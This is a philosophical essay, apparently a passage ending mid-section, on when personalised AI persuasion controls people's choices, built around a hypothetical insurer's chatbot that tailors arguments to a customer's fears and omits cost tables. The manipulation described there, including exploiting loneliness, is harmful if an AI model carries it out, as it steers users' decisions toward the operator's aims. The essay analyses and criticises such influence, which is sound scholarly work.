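# Controlling influence by personalised AI persuasion: when it is wrong and how to measure it

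## Personalised AI persuasion and the objection that it controls people

Personalised AI persuasion is the use of AI and information about a particular person to change what that person believes, wants or does. An advertiser does it by paying a platform to find the people most likely to buy. A social media company does something close to it when it ranks each user's feed by what that user will probably click on, and a chatbot can do it by choosing the argument that suits the person it is talking to. Philosophers call the wider practice automated influence, which means using AI to gather and analyse data about people, then using that analysis to target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour. The results may serve the person's own ends, those of whoever runs the system, or, usually, both. For example, a search engine helps people find things and earns money from the advertisements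 beside the results.

Critics of automated influence complain that companies take data without proper permission, that the messages mislead, and that people end up with things they never needed. Another objection is that some personalised influence gives one party control over another's choice, and that this would be wrong even if the company got its data honestly and said nothing false.

### The insurance case

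Suppose Ruth, a 58-year-old bookkeeper, is deciding whether to buy long-term care insurance. The policy would pay for a nursing home or a carer at home if she ever needs one. It costs $3,000 a year, which is a lot for her, and some sensible people in her position buy it while others don't. Three systems might affect what she does.

The first is a targeted advertisement. The insurer asks a platform to show its video to people in their fifties who have searched for nursing homes. Ruth sees the video and her 30-year-old neighbour doesn't, but its content would be the same for either of them.

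Ruth also scrolls through a feed ordered by a ranking algorithm. She once lingered on a story about a family who sold their house to pay for care, so over the next few weeks the algorithm puts more such stories near the top. Nobody has given her an argument for buying insurance, but by the time she thinks about the policy again, ruinous care bills seem to happen to everyone.

Then she opens a chat with the insurer's AI assistant, which asks what worries her. Ruth types that she doesn't much mind about the money but would hate her son to give up his job to look after her. The chatbot leaves out the cost tables and talks about what happens to the children of people without cover. If she had given the opposite answer, it would have shown her the tables.

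Ruth is the target, the person whose belief, desire or action somebody is trying to change. The influencer is the party trying to change it. In the advertisement and the chat, the influencer is the insurer, which uses the software as its instrument. The influencer is harder to identify in the feed, because a platform usually ranks posts to hold attention. The platform is trying to influence Ruth's scrolling, but unless somebody has paid it to, it is not obviously trying to influence her decision about the policy, and any effect on that decision is a by-product.

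Targeting means choosing which people receive a message or item, while tailoring means changing the content to suit the person who receives it. The video shows targeting without tailoring, and a chatbot that adapts to whoever uses it shows tailoring without targeting. Many real campaigns fall between the two, as when a firm tries several versions of an advertisement on several groups and keeps whichever works best on each. Good targeting finds the people whose decision the message would change, who may not be the likeliest buyers. If Ruth was going to buy the policy anyway, the insurer wasted the money it spent targeting her.

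### Coercion, persuasion and what lies between

In coercion, the influencer uses force or a threat that leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Ruth's employer would be coercing her if he told her to buy the policy or lose her job. In rational persuasion, the influencer changes the target's attitude only by giving reasons, which the target recognises and acts on. For example, an adviser might tell Ruth the odds of needing care and what it costs, then leave her to weigh them up.

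Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, and dwelling on something the target fears until the fear grows. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is and whether it includes all influence that is neither of those. Most of the accounts the entry surveys define it as influence that bypasses reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure, and a minority of philosophers doubt that any single definition will work.

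The influential paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) begins with the broadest sense of manipulation, which is steering or controlling something, as a pilot manipulates the controls in a cockpit. It then defines the manipulation of people more narrowly, as hidden influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages well but fits nagging badly, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging is hard not to notice. So whether the insurer's chatbot manipulates Ruth when it openly tries to sell her a policy depends a good deal on which theory one accepts.

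The control objection avoids some of these problems because it uses "control" in a sense closer to the one in which a pilot controls a plane. An influence is controlling when the outcome is largely up to the influencer rather than the target. Such influence comes in degrees, and it might work through tricks, pressure or neither.

### The objection stated

In numbered form, with S standing for any system one cares to examine, the objection runs:

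1. Exerting a controlling influence over another person's choice is pro tanto wrong.
2. System S, when somebody uses it in a certain way, exerts a controlling influence over its target's choice.
3. So using S in that way is pro tanto wrong.

An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong in one respect and so needs a justification, though it may be permissible all things considered. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is pro tanto wrong, but it is permissible if your child has just gone into hospital. The conclusion is therefore weaker than it may sound. A bank's chatbot might well be justified in steering Ruth away from a fraudster, but an insurer's wish to meet its sales target doesn't look like the right kind of justification.

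The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 1 is a moral claim, which its defenders usually support by appealing to autonomy or to people's standing as equals. Once it is clear what "controlling" means, Premise 2 is largely a factual claim, and it needs to be checked separately for each system and use. It could be false for the video Ruth saw and true for the chatbot, or false for everything in her story.

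Philosophers already debate a similar argument. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, forthcoming in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, calls it the control argument and describes it as by far the most widespread and intuitive account of the harm that automated influence does. The paper disputes it, citing evidence about how effective targeted advertising is and how people control their attention. According to the control argument, automated influence moves users in ways they have little or no control over. The numbered version requires more, since premise 2 is true only if someone else's aims determine what Ruth does. Ruth may have no control over a sudden low mood that puts her off paperwork for a week, but nobody else controls it either. Premise 2 is therefore harder to establish than the claim that something moved her.

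### Why it is not a complaint about privacy, lies or harm

Most public debate about personalised persuasion concerns stolen data, false claims and bad outcomes. The control objection could still apply to a version of Ruth's chat with the insurer that involved none of these.

Suppose first that Ruth gives her data freely. She types in every fact herself, after reading and understanding a notice that the insurer will use her answers to sell her a policy. The insurer buys nothing from data brokers and infers nothing she would mind it knowing. She seems to have no complaint about privacy left. But permission to use her answers doesn't include permission to settle her decision. A woman who tells a car salesman her budget lets him use it in his pitch, and she still expects to choose the car. If Ruth knew how strong the influence would be, then perhaps in agreeing to a sales conversation she agreed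 to whatever came of it, and her consent might remove the wrong. But the notice told her only what her answers would be used for, and nothing about how strongly they would be used to influence her.

Suppose also that everything the chatbot tells her is true. The costs are accurate, and so are the accounts of sons and daughters who left work to look after a parent. The insurer can still influence her, because the chatbot selects which truths to mention and how to put them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although the two statements describe the same fact. A system that could learn which wording works on Ruth in particular could influence her a lot without saying anything false.

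Finally, suppose that Ruth ends up no worse off. The policy is fairly priced, it suits her about as well as keeping the money would have, and she never regrets buying it. Suppose also that the insurer was pushing long-term care cover only because it was that month's priority. If the priority had been an annuity that suited her equally well, the chatbot would have persuaded her to buy that just as reliably. And if a rival had paid for the chatbot to talk her out of buying anything, she would have bought nothing. If all this is true, then what Ruth did depended on the insurer's plans, and her own deliberation made almost no difference to what she decided.

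The objection is to that dependence. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter can reasonably reject premise 1 by answering that no one lost anything, so no one did wrong. The usual remedies do not deal with the problem. A law that required consent for every use of data, together with a strictly enforced ban on false advertising, would not change the cleaned-up conversation.

In practice, the complaints tend to occur together. A company that has taken Ruth's private data without asking can probably use it to steer her better, and a company that can steer her can more easily sell her something bad.

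### From mass advertising to chat assistants

The worry about control long predates chatbots. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for kitchenware. Philosophers of business took up the question in the 1980s. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience or undermines their autonomy, partly by asking what it would take for one person to control another. Tom Beauchamp argued in 1984 that advertising can be manipulative when it influences people by means other than information.

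In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, Crisp (1987) replied to Arrington on autonomous desire, rational desire and choice, free choice, and control or manipulation. Crisp argues that persuasive advertising causes desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision, without the consumer's knowledge and for no good reason. Taken literally, this claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that most people who see a perfume advertisement don't buy the perfume. Michael Phillips later gathered a large body of empirical evidence and concluded in 1997 that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

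Both sides in that dispute assumed that everyone saw the same advertisement. The critics also objected mainly to advertising that works on feelings and associations, and less to advertising that gives people information. The chatbot differs on both points, because it gives Ruth information and reasons and tailors them to her.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static advertisements, which look the same to every viewer, from generative ones, where an AI system includes sponsored material in the reply it writes for one user. In their example, a user asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new company has paid to have its shoe discussed among the established brands. The user may be unable to tell which sentences are sponsored.

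Advertising in chat assistants now falls mostly on the static side of that line. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing some American ChatGPT users advertisements matched to the topic of the conversation, their past chats and their past interactions with advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements are labelled, kept separate from the chatbot's answers and do not influence them. In August, Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) described a more cautious arrangement, in which OpenAI uses people's activity only if they opt in and otherwise relies on the current topic, rough location and type of device. By October, the advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

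Assistants have gained access to much more information about their users. In November, Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, announced that Google was opening AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to information from Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app for people who opt in. Wallet came first, and Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, reported that Drive and the Gemini app would follow within a few weeks. A month before that announcement, Google changed its privacy policy so that what it learns from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape the ads in AI Mode, according to Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reported that Meta said in June it would use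 people's activity on other companies' apps and websites to personalise its chatbot's replies as well as its feeds.

Tailoring has started to appear in the advertisements too. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI is introducing a feature that adjusts an advertisement's wording to the context of the conversation. In September, OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. Schwartz (2026) writes in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an AI agent that the business sponsors, explain what matters to them and ask follow-up questions. The conversation carries a label and stays separate from the user's original chat. Apart from the label, it is almost the same as Ruth's conversation with her insurer.

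## What makes an influence controlling, and to what degree

When Ruth buys the policy after her chat, the insurer has influenced her, but the second premise of the control objection is true only if the outcome was largely up to the insurer. Philosophers disagree about what that takes. Some think it depends on what the influencer intended and how much it arranged, while others think it depends on whether the target could have resisted.

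### Arrington's three conditions

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, considered whether exaggeration, constant repetition and subliminal messages violate the autonomy of consumers. Part of the answer is a definition. According to Arrington, one person controls another's behaviour if and only if:

1. the controller intends the other person to act in a certain way;
2. this intention is what brings the action about; and
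3. the controller intends to see to it that everything the action requires is in place.

The first condition rules out side effects. If the platform ranks stories about care bills highly only to keep Ruth scrolling, nobody controls her decision about the policy, however much the stories affect it. The second rules out luck, such as when the insurer wants her to buy the policy and she does, but only because her sister told her to.

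The third condition is meant to separate control from mere influence. Arrington compares a brainwasher, who arranges everything a belief requires, with a good teacher, who offers information that students can take or leave. What the students come to believe also depends on their own interests. Arrington thinks advertisers are usually more like the teacher. An advertisement for hair dye makes a man want the dye only if he already wants to look young, and the advertiser didn't give him that desire. So the advertiser isn't trying to supply everything the purchase requires.

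A mugger relies on a desire he didn't create, his victim's desire to stay alive, yet he surely controls what she does with her purse. So the fact that Ruth already wanted her son to keep his job doesn't by itself show that the insurer's chatbot didn't control her. Arrington's fuller explanation of the third condition allows for such cases, because it requires only that the controller intend to bring about whatever necessary conditions would otherwise be missing. The victim's desire to live isn't missing, so the mugger only has to supply the threat. On this reading, though, appealing to existing desires no longer shows that advertisers aren't in control. We also have to ask what they would have done about a customer who lacked the desire.

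A television advertiser in 1982 showed everyone the same advertisement, which failed on anyone who didn't care about looking young. The chatbot asks Ruth what she cares about and picks an argument to match, whatever her answer. It can appeal to a desire she already has and doesn't need to create one. If it could do this reliably for nearly every customer, the insurer would come close to guaranteeing the sale, and Arrington describes a controller as someone who guarantees the effect.

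Arrington is less sure about the first condition. A car maker seems to hope that people will buy its car, which isn't the same as intending it. Some philosophers think that to intend something is just to want it and believe it will happen. On that view, a car maker with good market research might intend that 5% of viewers buy the car. Arrington leaves open whether it also intends that you buy the car if you are in that 5%. The question is easier to answer for the chatbot, even though nobody at the insurer has heard of Ruth, because the insurer set the software up to sell a policy to each person who opens the chat.

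Crisp replied that Arrington sets the standard for autonomy too low, and contrasted two purchases. In one, somebody reads about a clothes sale, goes to the shop and buys a jacket. The advertisement helped cause the desire for the jacket, but the buyer still asked whether it was nice and whether they could afford it. In the other, a New Jersey cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and sales go up in the interval. (The story is poorly documented, but Crisp and Arrington both use it.) Nobody stops the audience from doing as they like, but Crisp thinks they never really decide to buy ice cream, because the advertiser has made the decision for them. He thinks repetition, and slogans that link a product with unconscious desires for sex or status, do the same thing less dramatically.

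Crisp's test is whether the target made a genuine decision. Ruth seems to pass it in the chat, since she asks questions, thinks about her son and weighs what she has heard, much as the buyer of the jacket did. But in the cleaned-up version of the case, she would have weighed things just as carefully and bought the annuity if that had been the month's priority. Crisp's test doesn't capture how far someone else could choose what she decided. Arrington's conditions do better here because they are about the influencer's plans, but they make control all or nothing, so the insurer either controls Ruth or merely influences her.

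### A scale from noncontrolling to controlling

Faden and Beauchamp, in their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, treat control as a matter of degree. They argue that to agree to treatment autonomously, a patient must act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. They place influences on a continuum from wholly controlling, which subject a person's act entirely to someone else's will, to wholly noncontrolling. Coercion is always controlling, persuasion by reasons never is, and manipulation covers a wide range in between. Where a particular manipulation falls depends on how hard the person finds it to resist.

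An autonomous act has to be *substantially* free of control, but it doesn't have to be free of all influence, and hardly any act is. Only influences beyond some threshold defeat autonomous choice, and Faden and Beauchamp thought that where to put the threshold depends on its purpose. Ruth's video might make her a little more inclined to buy and still fall well short of the threshold. Showing that an advertisement changed what people did is therefore not enough to show that it controlled anybody.

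Douglas and De Marco (2024), in *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, describe a similar range for advertising. Subliminal advertising seems ethically problematic, while accurate, balanced information seems fine, and there is a wide grey area between them. Using AI-based microtargeted advertisements as their case, they ask where in this range influence becomes concerning and whether AI makes concerning influence more likely.

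If the chatbot gives Ruth only true and relevant reasons, its influence seems to count as persuasion on Faden and Beauchamp's scale, and so as noncontrolling, however reliably it gets her to buy. Anyone who thinks it controls her has to say either that picking reasons to fit her isn't rational persuasion or that rational persuasion can sometimes control.

How controlling an influence is also depends on which outcome we are talking about. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, starts from a real patient, here called Betty, who refused surgery for early cervical cancer. She felt well, and a racial bias kept her from trusting her doctor, who was black. In Kiener's fictional extension of the case, Betty believes almost anything she hears from white men in her religious community. Her doctor asks a nurse who fits this description to tell Betty to take the evidence seriously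 and then make up her own mind. Betty doesn't notice the arrangement and couldn't have resisted it.

In one version of the story, the patient thinks the nurse is telling her to have the operation, and she obeys. In the other, she looks at the evidence properly for the first time and agrees to surgery because of it. Kiener argues that her consent is voluntary in the second version. The nurse completely controlled whether the patient considered the evidence but left the decision about surgery to her.

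Ruth's feed might be like this. The ranking algorithm largely determines which stories she sees. It may considerably affect how common she thinks ruinous care bills are, but have only a modest effect on whether she buys insurance. But control over what people consider can carry over into what they decide. Kiener accepts that a doctor could invalidate a patient's consent by making some of the evidence vivid and the rest easy to overlook, which is much like leaving out the cost tables.

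### Being able to resist

Resistibility is how easily the target of an influence could avoid being swayed by it if they wanted to. Most of the work on it comes from the debate about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that make one option more likely to be chosen but leave the others available. The usual example is putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria.

Kiener separates two meanings of "easy to resist". It can mean that resisting takes little willpower, because the psychological pressure is low, or that it takes no special skill or knowledge. If the chatbot asks Ruth five times whether she wants to be a burden on her son, she needs willpower to resist but no expertise. A subliminal message exerts no pressure that she could feel, but she might need to know a lot of psychology to resist it.

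The words "if they wanted to" matter because someone who goes along with an influence may still have been able to resist it. Ruth may simply have liked the policy. Arrington offers a test in a discussion of free choice. A person who acts on impulse still acts voluntarily if they would have acted differently on learning of a good reason to. A man who buys a sports car knowing that his family will go hungry as a result fails this test and is a victim of compulsion, but a man who feels the same urge and keeps his money is not. To apply the test to Ruth, we can imagine that she learns, just before she signs, that her income is about to fall by $3,000 a year. If she would then close the chat, it hasn't compelled her.

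*Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) sets out and criticises the philosopher Yashar Saghai's influential account of when a person can easily resist an influence. On this account, she can do so if and only if she can become aware of the pressure on her, she can inhibit the inclination it triggers, and nothing about the influence or her circumstances seriously hinders her from doing both with little effort. The last condition means that her ability to resist can vary with her circumstances. Ruth might be perfectly able to handle a sales chat on an ordinary afternoon but much less able on the night after her mother's funeral.

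De Marco and Douglas think a nudge can be easy to resist even when its target can't easily become aware of it. If Saghai is right instead, a hidden influence is never easy to resist, which would be a good argument for labels and disclosure. As De Marco and Douglas set it out, the argument is that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent, because a permissible nudge must be easy to resist, the target can easily resist it only if she can easily become aware of it, and she can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.

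### Resisting an influence without noticing it

Ruth can easily see that her feed contains many stories about care bills. She may not realise that they change how common she thinks such bills are, and she may have no idea whether anybody put them there for that purpose. De Marco and Douglas distinguish these as facts about the environment, its effects and the nudger. They argue that a person can easily resist a nudge even if they can't easily find out about the last two.

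In De Marco and Douglas's main case, the chief executive of a company, Giovanni, wants staff to buy the cafeteria's expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has them put at eye level. Jacob has avoided that kind of food for years because he wants an athletic body. He looks around for something healthier and takes it. He doesn't know that the position of food affects what people choose, and he couldn't easily have found out that Giovanni had arranged the snacks this way. De Marco and Douglas say that Jacob resisted the nudge easily.

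Liliana's case addresses the possible objection that Jacob didn't resist anything because the snacks never tempted him. She is on a diet and feels tempted, partly because of where the food is. She reminds herself why she is dieting, thinks that one exception will make the next one easier, and walks on to the till. In another version, she pictures the chocolate pudding as mud and stops wanting it. She knows no more than Jacob about why the pudding is there.

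A better objection is that resisting a nudge means intending to go against the nudge itself, which nobody can do without knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that if this is what resisting means, then it doesn't matter much whether people can resist. Suppose a cafeteria puts salad at eye level to improve people's health. This barely affects one diner, who thinks it over and takes the pudding she would have taken anyway. If she can't easily find out about the nudge, then on the objector's definition she can't easily resist it. It is hard to believe that this gives the cafeteria a strong reason not to put the salad there. De Marco and Douglas propose instead that to resist a nudge towards an action, it is enough to intentionally do something contrary to that action.

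This seems right about cafeterias, but it doesn't apply so easily to Ruth. Jacob and Liliana both know what they want to eat before they see the food, so they can compare the nudge with that preference, whether or not they know it is a nudge. Ruth hasn't decided what she thinks about insurance. If her feed changes her beliefs about what care costs, she will feel that she has learned something, not that she is being tempted away from her plans. She may still be able to refuse the policy easily if she wants to, but this is less reassuring when the influence helps determine what she wants. Noticing the influence may matter much more for her than for Jacob.

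De Marco and Douglas think there is too little evidence to say whether disclosing an influence makes it easier to resist. The research they cite has often found that telling people about a nudge doesn't make it less effective. They also describe an employer who enrols staff in a pension by default and explains why. Some employees might take the explanation as expert advice, which would make it harder for them to opt out. Ruth might likewise find the chat harder to resist if she reads that the insurer's "care specialists" designed it.

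Noticing an influence may also not be enough to keep consent voluntary. In Kiener's other case, Alan says publicly that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, though he never has. Carl, a researcher with a grudge, ambushes him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan sees exactly what Carl is doing and still says yes. Kiener uses the case to suggest that consent can fail to be voluntary even when the influence is transparent and, in the usual sense, easy to resist.

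A target may resist an influence itself or someone's attempt to influence her. In a post on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog, De Marco imagines a cafeteria manager who wants to sell chocolate pudding but misreads a memo. He thinks people tend to avoid food at eye level, so he puts the salad there. A customer who takes the pudding has resisted the influence, which favoured salad, but has done what the manager was trying to get her to do. If another manager puts the salad at eye level because of a coin toss, the influence is the same, but nobody is trying to influence the customer, so she has no attempt to resist.

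Neither manager controls what people eat, because an influence is controlling only if it pushes people in the direction the influencer intends. The platform ranking Ruth's feed is like the manager with the coin, in that it has no aim about whether she buys the policy. If the insurer started paying the platform to show her more stories about care bills, her feed might look the same, but the insurer would now be using it to try to control what she buys.

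### Three dimensions of control

Resistibility measures how much an influence leaves up to the target. We also need to know how much the influencer can do. This has three dimensions worth separating, since an influence can be high on one and low on another.

The first factor is how probable the influencer can make its chosen outcome, compared with how probable it would have been otherwise. If Ruth was 95% likely to buy the policy before she opened the chat, we learn almost nothing about the chatbot from the sale.

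The second is how many different outcomes the influencer could have brought about. Someone who can only cut a plane's engines can make a crash nearly certain, but nobody would say they are flying it. Arrington's three conditions leave this out, since a brainwasher who knew how to instil only one belief could meet them all.

A message can be very effective and still push in only one direction. Suppose that half of the customers who get a certain scam call would send the money, and that a warning from their bank, describing the caller's script word for word, cuts this to 2%. The bank has no message that would get 98% of them to pay the scammer, so it can only choose between 2%, by warning them, and 50%, by saying nothing. In its most extreme form, the chatbot can talk almost anyone into the care policy, into the annuity, or out of buying anything. It might be no better than the bank's warning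 at producing any one result, but it lets the insurer choose which result to produce.

Conversely, a system can have a wide choice of outcomes to promote without being able to make any of them likely. For example, a website that lists 40 hotels might be able to raise any one hotel's share of bookings from 2% to 6% by moving it to the top.

The second dimension concerns what an influencer *could* do, so somebody can score highly on it without ever doing it. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) discusses the objection that nudging by governments creates relations of "alien control", in which some people can impose their will on others. Schmidt answers that governments can avoid this if their nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Whether merely holding such power is wrong depends on why control is wrong.

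The third dimension is how well the influence withstands the target's efforts and existing preferences. Jacob resisted Giovanni's nudge without effort because he already preferred healthy food, while Liliana had to make an effort to resist. An influence can withstand one but not the other. A charity collector on the doorstep may get money out of people who would much rather not give, but anyone who has prepared a polite refusal can get away. Slow music in a shop might make customers slightly more likely to buy wine whether or not they try to ignore it, but a teetotaller will still leave without any.

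The music is also a weak influence that is hard to resist. If it raises the share of customers who buy wine from 20% to 22%, it has little effect on what most of them do, but they can't do anything about that effect. A navigation app is nearly the opposite. Drivers usually take whichever of a dozen routes it suggests, so it scores high on the first two dimensions. But a driver who wants to stop at a bakery on the way just ignores it. Drivers follow the app so often because most of them don't care which road they take.

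It is risky to infer that an influence is hard to resist because it works. De Marco and Douglas note that several writers on nudging make this inference, and they aren't convinced by it. An influence can work on nearly everybody because nobody minds, and a researcher who only counts how many people complied can't tell whether it was hard to resist.

If controlling influence leaves the outcome largely up to the influencer rather than the target, the navigation app doesn't control drivers, because any driver with a reason to go another way can do so. I expect some people will disagree, because on a normal day the route depends on the app and hardly at all on the driver.

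 The two sides are looking at different things: what drivers actually do, and what they could do if they cared.

We also have no obvious way to combine the three dimensions into one score. If one influence is at least as high as another on all three, and higher on at least one, we can call it more controlling. A mugger with a knife scores higher than Ruth's video on all three, since he can make it very likely that she hands over her purse, could have demanded her car instead, and doesn't have to worry about her preferences. The feed and the chat are harder to rank. The chat is probably better at getting her to buy something today, and the insurer can choose what. But she knows that it is a sales conversation, and she can close the window. The feed influences any single decision less, but it might be harder to escape, because by the time she thinks about insurance it has already changed what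 she considers normal.

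## Why controlling another person's choices might be wrong

Even if the insurer's chatbot controlled whether Ruth bought the policy, the insurer may not have wronged her. Premise 1 of the control objection is that it did, at least pro tanto, but so far the only support for that premise is its intuitive appeal. Control might be wrong in itself, or it might matter only because of what usually comes with it.

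Philosophers have mostly asked why manipulation might be wrong, and their answers apply only partly to control, because a clumsy guilt trip can be manipulative without controlling anyone.

### Loss of autonomy

Being autonomous means, roughly, running your life by your own values. A controlling influence leaves the outcome largely up to somebody else, so it seems to reduce the target's autonomy almost by definition. This explanation works best when the influence makes people act against what they have decided. For example, suppose a gambler has resolved to quit, but a casino app learns what time of night his resolve tends to weaken and sends him free spins then. He keeps gambling, as the casino wanted, despite his decision to stop.

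But influence can also help people stick to what they have decided. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. He seems to have supported her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her some other way, which suggests that manipulating her was still pro tanto wrong. If so, loss of autonomy can't be the whole explanation. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that the friend reduced her autonomy at the time but increased it over the following years. This explains both why we would prefer another method and why he was right to go ahead.

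The philosopher Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship.

Buss's first argument is weaker when applied to control than to manipulation. Ruth certainly makes a choice in the chat, but the complaint is that somebody else could determine which choice she makes. Buss's second argument applies equally to both, because if people would willingly accept some kinds of control, it is hard to see how those kinds violate their autonomy.

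### Accepting the process

Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, develops a similar thought into an account of when advertisers may shape people's desires. It relies on the philosopher John Christman's view that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it came about. On this view, a person's desire is autonomous if:

1. they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention;
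2. their lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Aylsworth applies these conditions to three imaginary people. Maya gets her news from social media sites that play on her unconscious fears to keep her reading, and she buys things she doesn't need as a result. Ricardo has told his favourite site that he wants to see a wide range of viewpoints, but he keeps going back to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him advertisements that subtly link reading widely with sex appeal. He starts reading more widely, but thinks he does so because he enjoys the new articles. Samantha has tried everything to give up smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who gets her to quit by exploiting an unconscious fear.

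Crisp's argument seems to imply that all three influences are wrong, because each bypasses the person's reasoning. Aylsworth objects that the cases are very different. Maya would reject the process if she understood it, while Samantha might well accept it. Ricardo might accept it or reject it, since he might find the part about sex appeal humiliating. On Aylsworth's view, an advertiser may shape someone's desires if that person accepts the process, or would accept it on reflection. But Aylsworth thinks most manipulative advertising fails this test, because people don't typically want someone to plant desires in them for profit.

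One difficulty is that influence can shape what people are willing to accept. Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising promotes a consumer way of life along with the products, and someone who has absorbed that way of life will probably approve of the desires that come with it. After months of stories about ruinous care bills, Ruth might say she is glad the feed showed them to her. Christman's second condition should rule out the worst cases, such as brainwashing, but it is much harder to apply to a slow change in what someone finds normal.

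Another difficulty is that hypothetical consent is weaker than actual consent. If a patient is awake and able to answer, a surgeon can't operate just because the patient would have said yes. Samantha asked for hypnosis, whereas Ricardo asked only for diverse news, and the site inferred what else he would accept without asking him.

### Hidden influence and exploited weaknesses

Other philosophers think the wrong lies in the influencer's methods. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a manipulator hides the influence and also targets and exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. Nearly everyone shares some of these, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. Others are specific to a particular person at a particular time, and digital surveillance makes them much easier to find.

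The paper cites a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents describing an ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. If a company used such an ability to sell diet pills to a girl on an evening when she felt useless, the account would explain well what was wrong. The girl would be acting for reasons she couldn't recognise, and she would feel manipulated if she found out later.

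On this account, hiding an influence matters because people can usually take it into consideration once they know about it, but sometimes they can't. De Marco and Douglas pointed out that research has often found that telling people about a nudge doesn't make it less effective. The insurer's chatbot could tell Ruth that lonely customers buy more after a few kind words and that she seems lonely, and then say the kind words. It would have hidden nothing, and she might buy the policy anyway. The insurer would still have exploited her loneliness, and it is odd to think that announcing the plan would make this all right.

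*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) argues that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Klenk's view, a manipulator doesn't care whether the method shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The kind words fit this description because they have nothing to do with whether Ruth needs insurance. The description also fits software that tries thousands of messages and keeps whatever sells, even if nobody at the company intended to exploit anyone.

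### Induced mistakes

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Some mistakes are faulty mental states, such as a false belief, an emotion that is out of proportion, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. The other kind is akrasia, acting against your own better judgement. A father who buys his daughter a phone after a week of nagging may believe nothing false about phones, but he gives in while still thinking she shouldn't have one.

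So the account covers both tricks and pressure, which most rival accounts don't. It also applies well to Ruth's feed, because the stories may all be true but they lead her into the mistake of overestimating how often care bills ruin people.

Noggle sets out the account again in a new paper and debates it with the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (De Marco and Davies, *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, 2026). Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in a way that explains why manipulation is wrong. Being manipulated often feels like a violation, but making a mistake usually doesn't. If a stranger gives you wrong directions in good faith, you end up just as lost as if he had tricked you, but you have no reason to feel violated.

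The account also runs into a problem if we use it to explain what is wrong with control. In the cleaned-up version of the chat, the policy and the annuity suited Ruth equally well. If she bought either with true beliefs and sensible priorities, she made no mistake, yet the insurer chose which one she bought. Noggle could reply that the chatbot left out the cost tables, which may have led her to give cost too little weight. But if we suppose that the chatbot included the tables and was just as effective, the account gives us no reason to object.

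### Using people as mere means

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland start with the influencer's attitude. They discuss political microtargeting, which means using people's data to send them tailored political messages. Nobody knows how much it affected the Brexit referendum or the American election of 2016, and perhaps nobody ever will. Jongepier and Wieland think we can judge the campaigners without that evidence, which we couldn't do if microtargeting were wrong only because of its effects. They quote a colleague who disliked the "indifferent attitude towards me" of companies that used personalised advertisements, and didn't worry about which shoes the advertisements got people to buy.

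Jongepier and Wieland base their explanation on Kant's idea that it is wrong to use people merely as means. The word "merely" matters because using people isn't wrong in general; we use others whenever we get their help to paint a wall. Jongepier and Wieland follow the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, on whose reading you use someone merely as a means when you use them without really caring whether they consent. "Merely" can't just mean keeping the person uninformed, because someone whom doctors force into a vaccine trial may know exactly what is going on, and it can't mean ignoring their protests, because the victim of a false promise doesn't know there is anything to protest about.

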